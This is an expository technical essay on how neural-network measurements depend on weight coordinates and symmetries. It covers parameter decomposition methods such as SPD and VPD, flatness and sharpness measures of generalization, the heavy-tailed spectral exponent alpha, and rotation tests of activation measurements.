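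To decide which components matter for an input, APD estimates the effect of removing each one from gradients. If $J$ contains the derivatives of the network's $m$ outputs with respect to the weights, the importance of component $P_c$ is the square root of

$$\frac1m\,\|JP_c\|^2=\frac1m\,P_c^\top J^\top J\,P_c .$$

This is the component's squared length under a Gauss-Newton-type metric for a single input. It weights all outputs equally, but it doesn't depend on the units of the weights. The estimate can be inaccurate because it is only first-order and removing a component is a large change. Braun and colleagues give the example of an attention head that already puts nearly all its weight on one token, where small changes have almost no effect but larger ones may have more.

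*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced this estimate with direct tests. Its method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one parts, $U_cV_c^\top$, and trains a small network to predict how important each part is for a given input, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies each part by a random number between $g_c$ and 1 and penalizes any change in the output. A part with $g_c=0$ can therefore shrink by any amount, while a part with $g_c=1$ stays whole. A further penalty keeps the $g_c$ small, so that a part gets a high $g_c$ only if removing it would change the output.

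Testing many combinations of components matters because some false decompositions pass simpler tests. For example, one could use several unrelated networks as components, each good at one task, and add a final component equal to the original weights minus all the others. The components would sum to the original weights, and each task would need only one of them, but they would reveal nothing about the original network. Removing only some of the unused components would expose the problem, because the final component would no longer cancel the rest.

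A reader of the forum post about *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* objected that requiring the parts to add up to the weights defeats the purpose when features overlap. Suppose three unit vectors lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and a layer passes its input on unchanged. One can split this layer into three equal parts, one for each vector. When the input is the first vector, the first part supplies only two thirds of the output, and the other two supply the rest. If the later layers respond linearly, all three parts are necessary, so the split simplifies nothing. If the missing third makes no difference after a later threshold, the first part is enough. The method's success with overlapping features therefore depends on the network's nonlinearities and on how much error one accepts.

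### Decomposing a language model

SPD's first tests used toy models whose mechanisms were already known. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a successor, VPD, to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. VPD differs from SPD in three main ways. It searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage, as well as trying random ones. It also penalizes parts that are active often, because a single rank-one part can otherwise combine two unrelated computations. Finally, it treats the difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts as one more part, which should be removable on any input without changing the network's output.

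The result had about 10,000 parts in use, of which an average of 205 were important for any one token. Many of the parts activated on recognizable kinds of text, and some attention computations were spread over several heads. The table shows how well the model predicted new text with different parts switched on and the leftover part excluded. The last column shows what fraction of the original training run the model needed to reach the same loss.

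| Parts used | Loss | Equivalent training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100 |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82.4 |
| Unimportant parts shrunk at random | 2.84 | 26.9 |
| Only parts with importance above zero | 2.94 | 11.8 |

The small set of important parts reproduces much of the model's behavior, but the behavior it misses corresponds to most of the model's training. A commenter on the forum post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* doubted that transformers are sparse enough for such methods, and these figures don't resolve that doubt. A search for damaging removals reached a KL divergence from the original predictions of 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, but the parts still fall well short of the ideal that one can safely remove the unimportant ones in any combination.

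### What testing by removal avoids

Rescaling a network's hidden units or attention heads is a linear operation on the weights, so applying it to every part of a decomposition gives parts that add up to the rescaled weights. If we multiply corresponding parts of the original and rescaled decompositions by the same numbers, the two resulting networks compute the same function. Every removal test therefore gives the same result before and after rescaling, and none requires a metric on the weights. Other components of these methods are less robust to rescaling.

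| Ingredient | Where it appears | Same after rescaling? |
|---|---|---|
| Output change after removing parts | APD, SPD, VPD | Yes |
| Importance estimated from gradients | APD | Yes |
| Rank of a part | SPD and VPD, fixed at one | Yes |
| Singular values raised to a power | APD | No |
| Squared error in the weights | APD, SPD and, for the leftover part, VPD | Only if the error is zero |
| Activation strength, $\lVert U_c\rVert\,V_c^\top z$ | VPD, to describe parts | No |

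APD uses a simplicity penalty as a substitute for rank, but rescaling can change the penalty without changing the rank. In the attention example, both versions of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ have rank 2, yet with $p=\tfrac12$ the penalty is 4.83 for the original pair and 5.41 for the rescaled one. Squared error causes a similar problem because it penalizes an error of 0.1 in a weight of 10 as much as the same error in a weight of 0.1, even if the second does far more damage.

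Removal tests assume that the stored weights are the sum of the network's mechanisms. Braun and colleagues call this parameter linearity and say that whether it holds in large networks is an empirical question. Linear changes of coordinates preserve sums, but other changes don't. For example, if a weight of 4 is the sum of parts 3 and 1, storing its square root gives 2, but the square roots of the parts add up to about 2.73.

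According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), local loss landscape decomposition (L3D) reconstructs the gradients of individual examples instead of the weights. The parts then don't have to sum to the network, but measuring the error in a gradient also requires a metric. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce the computation by looking only for the parts that handle chosen inputs and grouping everything else into one large component. They extracted a submodel for CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages, this way.

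Even with removal tests, the metric can influence which decomposition training finds, through the squared-error penalty and the optimizer. One could measure this influence by decomposing a network and a rescaled copy of it with the same settings, using several random seeds for each. If the parts differed more between the two networks than between seeds, the extra difference would come from the coordinates.

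## Can flatness or the spectrum of the weights show how well a model learned?

While decomposition methods are used to find what a network learned, other methods reduce its weights to a single number meant to show how well it learned, meaning how well it will do on unseen data. Two popular measures are the flatness of the loss around the trained weights and the spread of a weight matrix's singular values.

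### Flat minima

A minimum is flat if the loss stays nearly the same over a wide region around it, and sharp if the loss rises quickly. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in the 1990s that flat minima should generalize better. The usual reasoning is that weights in a wide flat region can be specified less precisely, so the network has a shorter description and less room to overfit. *FAM* (2023), which proposes a way to train for flatness, cites a large comparison in which flatness measures correlated strongly with how well networks performed.

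Common measures of sharpness are the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, its trace, and the largest rise in the loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. All three rely on Euclidean length. Dinh and colleagues used the ReLU rescaling symmetry to show that rescaling a network's weights can change these measures without changing the function the network computes.

Take the network with one weight per layer, $w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)$, trained on one example with input 1, label 1 and loss $\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$. Every pair of positive weights with $w_1w_2=1$ is a minimum, and there

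$$H=\begin{pmatrix}w_2^2&1\\1&w_1^2\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 0 and $w_1^2+w_2^2$. All the settings in the table compute the same function.

| Weights | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Largest rise in loss within distance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.011 |
| (10, 0.1) | 100 | 0.50 |
| (100, 0.01) | 10,000 | 50 |

Dinh and colleagues prove that, at any minimum of a ReLU network with a nonzero Hessian, rescaling the weights can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large without changing the function the network computes. In deep networks, rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once, so counting the sharp directions isn't a reliable measure of flatness either.

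Measuring flatness by the volume of the flat region fails for a different reason. In the example, the loss is below 0.005 wherever $w_1w_2$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Between $w_1=1$ and $w_1=T$, this strip has area $0.2\ln T$, which grows without limit as $T$ increases. Every minimum is therefore infinitely flat by this measure, so the measure can't distinguish a good network from a bad one.

The construction shows that sharpness isn't a property of the function a network computes. It doesn't show that training ever reaches a setting like $(100,0.01)$. Dinh and colleagues accept that, among minima found by standard training, those that generalize well tend to be flatter, so flatness could still be a useful predictor of generalization for networks trained this way.

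Flatness does not guarantee generalization, even in two-layer ReLU networks. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) identifies three kinds of case for these networks. In the first, flatness provably implies generalization. In the second, some of the flattest networks generalize badly, and algorithms that minimize sharpness also fail to generalize. In the third, such bad flat networks exist but the algorithms generalize anyway, so something besides flatness must explain their success. Rescaling can't explain why the bad networks are flat, because they are already as flat as possible. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that, on synthetic tasks, both sharp and flat models can generalize perfectly.

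### Repairing the measure

Several repairs make sharpness insensitive to rescaling. Adaptive sharpness measures each weight's change relative to the weight's own size. It is the largest rise in the loss among changes $\delta$ with

$$\sum_i\frac{\delta_i^2}{\theta_i^2}\le r^2 .$$

Relative flatness, which Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, multiplies curvature by the size of the weights in one layer:

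$$\sum_{j,k}\langle w_j,w_k\rangle\,\operatorname{tr}(H_{jk}).$$

Here $w_j$ is the list of weights entering unit $j$, and $H_{jk}$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to $w_j$ and $w_k$. The Fisher–Rao norm, $\theta^\top F\theta$, measures the length of the entire weight vector with the Fisher matrix $F$. Kristiadi and colleagues replace $H$ with the metric-corrected Hessian $M^{-1}H$.

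| Measure | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue of $M^{-1}H$, with $M=I$ | 2 | 100 |
| Adaptive sharpness, $r=0.1$ | 0.0107 | 0.0107 |
| Relative flatness of the first layer | 1 | 1 |
| Fisher–Rao norm | 4 | 4 |

The metric correction doesn't help here because it accounts for changes of coordinates, not symmetries. It also can't improve a correlation across networks that all use the Euclidean metric in the same coordinates, because $M^{-1}H$ then equals $H$.

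Petzka and colleagues derive relative flatness from the effect of small changes in a layer's features on the loss, and report that it correlates strongly with generalization. According to *FAM*, relative flatness matches this effect exactly at a local minimum if small changes in the features don't change the correct labels. In linear regression, the Hessian $H$ doesn't depend on the weights, so relative flatness is a constant times $\|w\|^2$, which is the ridge penalty.

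The Fisher–Rao norm solves the rescaling problem, but it treats the weights as a displacement from zero, so storing each weight as its square root would change the result. An alternative is to measure the largest rise in the loss among steps of Fisher length $r$, which does not depend on how the weights are stored. But at a perfect fit with squared error, the Hessian equals the Fisher matrix, so this rise is about $r^2/2$ in every network and cannot distinguish one network from another.

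### Sharpness without the attention symmetries

Adaptive sharpness works less well for transformers. Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, suspected that the cause was the larger symmetry between an attention head's query weights $W_Q$ and key weights $W_K$. They chose two metrics that this symmetry leaves unchanged. For a small change $(\Delta_Q,\Delta_K)$, the squared lengths are

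$$\operatorname{tr}\!\big((W_QW_Q^\top)^{-1}\Delta_Q\Delta_Q^\top\big)+\operatorname{tr}\!\big((W_KW_K^\top)^{-1}\Delta_K\Delta_K^\top\big)$$

and

$$\operatorname{tr}\!\big(W_KW_K^\top\,\Delta_Q\Delta_Q^\top\big)+\operatorname{tr}\!\big(W_QW_Q^\top\,\Delta_K\Delta_K^\top\big).$$

Geodesic sharpness is the largest rise in the loss within a fixed distance $r$ under one of these metrics. The movements must be perpendicular to the symmetry directions and follow geodesics, the curved counterparts of straight lines. In the one-weight-per-layer example, the first metric is the same one used in adaptive sharpness, and moving along a geodesic multiplies each weight by an exponential factor. For $r=0.1$, geodesic sharpness is 0.0115 at both $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$, slightly above the 0.0107 found by moving in a straight line.

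Da Silva and colleagues compared sharpness with the generalization gap, the difference between performance on training and test data. The table gives Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in which the sharper model has the larger gap, minus the share in which it has the smaller gap.

| Models | Number | Adaptive | Geodesic, first metric | Geodesic, second metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal networks, synthetic data | 50 | −0.68 | −0.83 | −0.86 |
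| CLIP image models fine-tuned on ImageNet | 72 | −0.41 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
| BERT language models fine-tuned on MNLI | 35 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

Removing the symmetry strengthened the correlation in all three groups, but in the first two, sharper models generalized better. On ImageNet, the sharper of two models had the smaller gap in about 85 percent of pairs. Da Silva and colleagues call this sign change surprising. Because of it, someone with a single new model can't tell whether low sharpness indicates better generalization without first testing similar models. The BERT result is also less certain, since tau would have a standard error of about 0.12 for 35 independent models with no real relationship.

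After removing a symmetry, we still have to choose a metric. Suppose a network's output is the product $p$ of two weights and matches its label exactly. To leading order, its sharpness under squared error is $p^2r^2$ with the first metric, which grows with the size of the output, and $r^2$ with the second, which doesn't depend on the output. In the experiments, the two metrics gave similar correlations.

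### Judging a network by its spectrum

Sharpness requires data, because it measures changes in the loss. Martin and Mahoney proposed a theory, heavy-tailed self-regularization, that judges a network from its weights alone. For a weight matrix $W$, they look at the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $W^\top W$, which are the squared singular values, and fit a power law to the largest ones, so that the density falls off as $\lambda^{-\alpha}$. A standard estimate from the $n$ eigenvalues above a cutoff $\lambda_{\min}$ is

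$$\alpha=1+\frac{n}{\sum_i\ln(\lambda_i/\lambda_{\min})}.$$

With a cutoff of 1, the eigenvalues 1, 2, 4 and 8 give an alpha of 1.96, while the more even set 1, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 gives 5.05. Real fits use more eigenvalues, but a more even spectrum still gives a larger alpha. According to the theory, most layers of a well-trained network have an alpha between 2 and 6, with lower values indicating overfitting and higher values underfitting. Researchers have used alpha to decide how heavily to prune each layer, to set learning rates and to choose when to stop training.

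*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) begins its criticism with Dinh and colleagues' construction, which multiplies one layer by $b$ and divides the next by $b$. This multiplies the first layer's eigenvalues by $b^2$. Any statistic that depends on their overall size, such as the Frobenius norm or the largest singular value, can therefore be arbitrarily large or small. Alpha doesn't change, because it uses only ratios of eigenvalues.

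Alpha, the power-law exponent fitted to the eigenvalues of a layer's WᵀW, can change when each hidden unit is rescaled separately. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) writes out this unit-by-unit rescaling symmetry. Suppose a layer has four ReLU units whose incoming weight vectors are perpendicular, with squared lengths 1, 2, 4 and 8. These are also the nonzero eigenvalues of WᵀW, so alpha is 1.96, which counts as overfit. Rescaling the units to squared lengths 1, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6, and adjusting their outgoing weights to compensate, leaves every output the same but raises alpha to 5.05, which counts as well trained.

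### Resetting layers

Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 100 networks to classify MNIST digits, each with five hidden layers of 512 units. The networks averaged 96.8 percent accuracy. They then replaced the weights of one layer at a time, either resetting them to their values before training or drawing new random ones from the same distribution. The table shows averages for the resets.

| Layer | Alpha after training | Change in accuracy after reset (points) | Predictions unchanged (%) | Rise in loss |
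|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.82 | −39.9 | 57 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 4.21 | −6.3 | 92 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 4.13 | −1.9 | 96 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 4.14 | −1.4 | 97 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 4.19 | −1.7 | 96 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 3.79 | −7.0 | 91 | 0.52 |

Resetting layers 3 to 5 hardly affected accuracy, but it often raised alpha far above 6. Replacing any layer's weights with new random ones reduced accuracy to about 10 percent, the level of guessing, but gave alphas similar to those of the reset layers, so alpha couldn't be used to distinguish harmless replacements from ruinous ones. A random layer can even look well trained by this measure, since 16.6 percent of 10,000 random layers of this size had an alpha between 2 and 6.

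Mason-Williams and colleagues again replaced the weights of single layers with random ones in larger public models. The table gives averages over layers of the same kind. Accuracy measures image classification for ViT and next-token prediction for the language models.

| Model and layers replaced | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Alpha of new layer | Alpha between 2 and 6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
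| ViT, attention inputs | 79.1 | 77.8 | 18.0 | 1.7 |
| ViT, first MLP matrix | 79.1 | 52.8 | 16.7 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large, attention inputs | 43.9 | 43.6 | 22.9 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large, first MLP matrix | 43.9 | 41.8 | 24.4 | 0 |
| Pythia-1B, attention inputs | 47.7 | 41.6 | 33.6 | 0 |
| Pythia-1B, first MLP matrix | 47.7 | 32.2 | 29.3 | 0 |

The rank correlation between alpha and accuracy across all replaced layers was close to zero for ViT and the smaller GPT-2 (both $-0.04$), and weak for GPT-2 Large ($-0.13$). In ResNet34, another image model, 43 percent of the random downsampling layers had an alpha in the recommended range, even though replacing these layers cut average accuracy from 73.3 to 15.8 percent.

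### Does this refute the claim about alpha?

Mason-Williams and colleagues call these replacements functionally preserving reparameterizations. The replacements change the weights themselves, so they aren't reparameterizations in the sense used here, and they also change the function. Resetting layer 3, 4 or 5 of the digit classifier leaves about 96 percent of its answers the same, but the KL divergence from the original predictions is about 0.3, roughly the effect of cutting the probability of the right digit from 99 to 70 percent. In Pythia-1B, replacing even the attention inputs lowers accuracy by 6 points. A statistic that changes under such a replacement might therefore reflect a real difference in the function.

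Defenders of alpha can reply that the theory rates how well each layer is trained, and a layer with random weights isn't trained. An alpha of 18 would then be correct, and the experiments would show only that a network can work despite an untrained layer. In the table for larger models, alpha falls outside the recommended range for nearly every random layer, as the theory predicts.

They could add that the original claim was about networks produced by ordinary training. Among those networks, alpha could predict quality even if someone can change it by hand without changing the function, just as shoe size predicts height even though wearing bigger shoes doesn't make anyone taller. This reply also applies to the example with separately scaled units, and defenders of flatness can make the same reply to Dinh and colleagues.

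The reply doesn't justify adjusting training to bring alpha into the recommended range, which assumes that doing so improves the network. Mason-Williams and colleagues tested that assumption. They wrote each weight matrix as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, fixed $\Sigma$ to keep alpha in one of three ranges (2 to 6, 10 to 12, or 18 to 20), and trained only $U$ and $V$. They report no statistically meaningful difference in accuracy between the ranges. Ten networks in the last range averaged 90.2 percent accuracy, compared with 96.8 percent from ordinary training. The researchers attribute this gap to the strong constraint of fixing the singular values.

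In a related experiment, all the singular values started at 1. Training $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ together gave 97.5 percent accuracy with an average alpha of 34.5. Keeping the singular values fixed at 1, where alpha is around 100,000, gave 95.5 percent. Training only the singular values gave the lowest alpha, 10.2, but also the lowest accuracy, 37.2 percent. These networks are better counterexamples than the edited ones because training produced them, though from an unusual starting point.

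Initialization also helps explain why alpha so often falls between 2 and 6. Networks that started with a higher alpha tended to finish with a higher one, and standard initialization led to values in the recommended range. Networks that started above 6 still learned the task, and their alpha fell as they trained.

A power law may describe the eigenvalues poorly. When Mason-Williams and colleagues pooled the eigenvalues of their 100 digit classifiers, a log-normal distribution fit significantly better than a power law in every layer. For GPT-2 Large, the comparison was inconclusive in all 145 layers.

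The evidence from Mason-Williams and colleagues doesn't fully support their conclusion that alpha is unrelated to performance or training. Their digit classifiers show some relation to training, since the hidden layers had alphas in the recommended range after training and about five in six random layers did not. The experiments do show that a network can generalize well with an alpha far outside that range, at least on MNIST, and that the alpha of a replaced layer is a poor predictor of how much damage the replacement does. The best way to test whether alpha predicts quality among ordinary networks is to compare many models of the same design that differ in test accuracy. The 100 digit classifiers are too similar for this, since the standard deviation of their accuracy is only about 0.6 percentage points.

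### Function-preserving changes as a test

The same kind of test applies to other measurements. Researchers can change the weights without changing the function, then repeat the measurement. If the result changes, the measurement reflects something besides the function. This is a serious problem for a claim about generalization or behavior, but it may not be for a claim about how training unfolded. Exact symmetries give the clearest results. If a change only approximately preserves the function, researchers also have to report how much the predictions changed.

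In *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, Karasan (2026) ran such a test on a measurement of activations. Karasan gave five language models, with 0.5 to 1.7 billion weights, passages that either contained or lacked the evidence for an answer. Karasan then rotated the coordinates of the activations that pass between layers and adjusted the neighboring weights to compensate. On test prompts, the models generated the same tokens as before, and log-probabilities changed by less than 0.0001.

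The measurement, called parallel analysis, counts how many directions of variation in the activations are more than noise. It shuffles each coordinate's values across the tokens of a passage to destroy the correlations between coordinates, then keeps the leading directions whose variance exceeds what the shuffled data produce. The scoring method then checks how much of the answer's activations lies in those directions to decide whether the passage contains the evidence.

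The shuffling depends on the coordinates. Suppose the activations have two coordinates and vary along only one direction, with variance 4. If that direction is the first coordinate axis, then with many tokens the covariance matrices before and after shuffling are about

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

so the direction doesn't stand out and the count is 0. After a rotation by 45 degrees, they are about

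$$\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The largest variance is still 4 in the real data but only 2 in the shuffled data, so the count is 1.

Karasan compared the results before and after five rotations of each model, on three sets of questions. In the median comparison, the count changed for 79 percent of passages and the decision about the evidence changed for 26 percent. A typical count was 39, and counts usually changed by only a few. Random shuffling explains little of this. In a control on four of the models, reshuffling without rotation changed a median of 6 percent of the counts and none of 1,200 decisions.

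Most of the counts fell after rotation, so part of the change in decisions may come from keeping the old threshold, and a new one might restore some of those decisions. But no threshold can correct the 10 percent of cases in which rotation reversed the order of the two passages for the same question.

Two alternative scores use only inner products between activations, which rotations preserve, and rotation changed these scores by less than one part in ten million. They recognized passages with evidence about as well as the score based on parallel analysis. Their median areas under the ROC curve were 0.70 and 0.71, compared with 0.70 for parallel analysis, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Removing the dependence on coordinates therefore did not reduce accuracy here.

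Rotations are a limited test because they preserve Euclidean lengths and angles. The query–key symmetry inside an attention head also allows stretching, which could change a score that passes Karasan's test. A measurement of query or key activations would therefore have to stay the same under every invertible matrix that the head allows.
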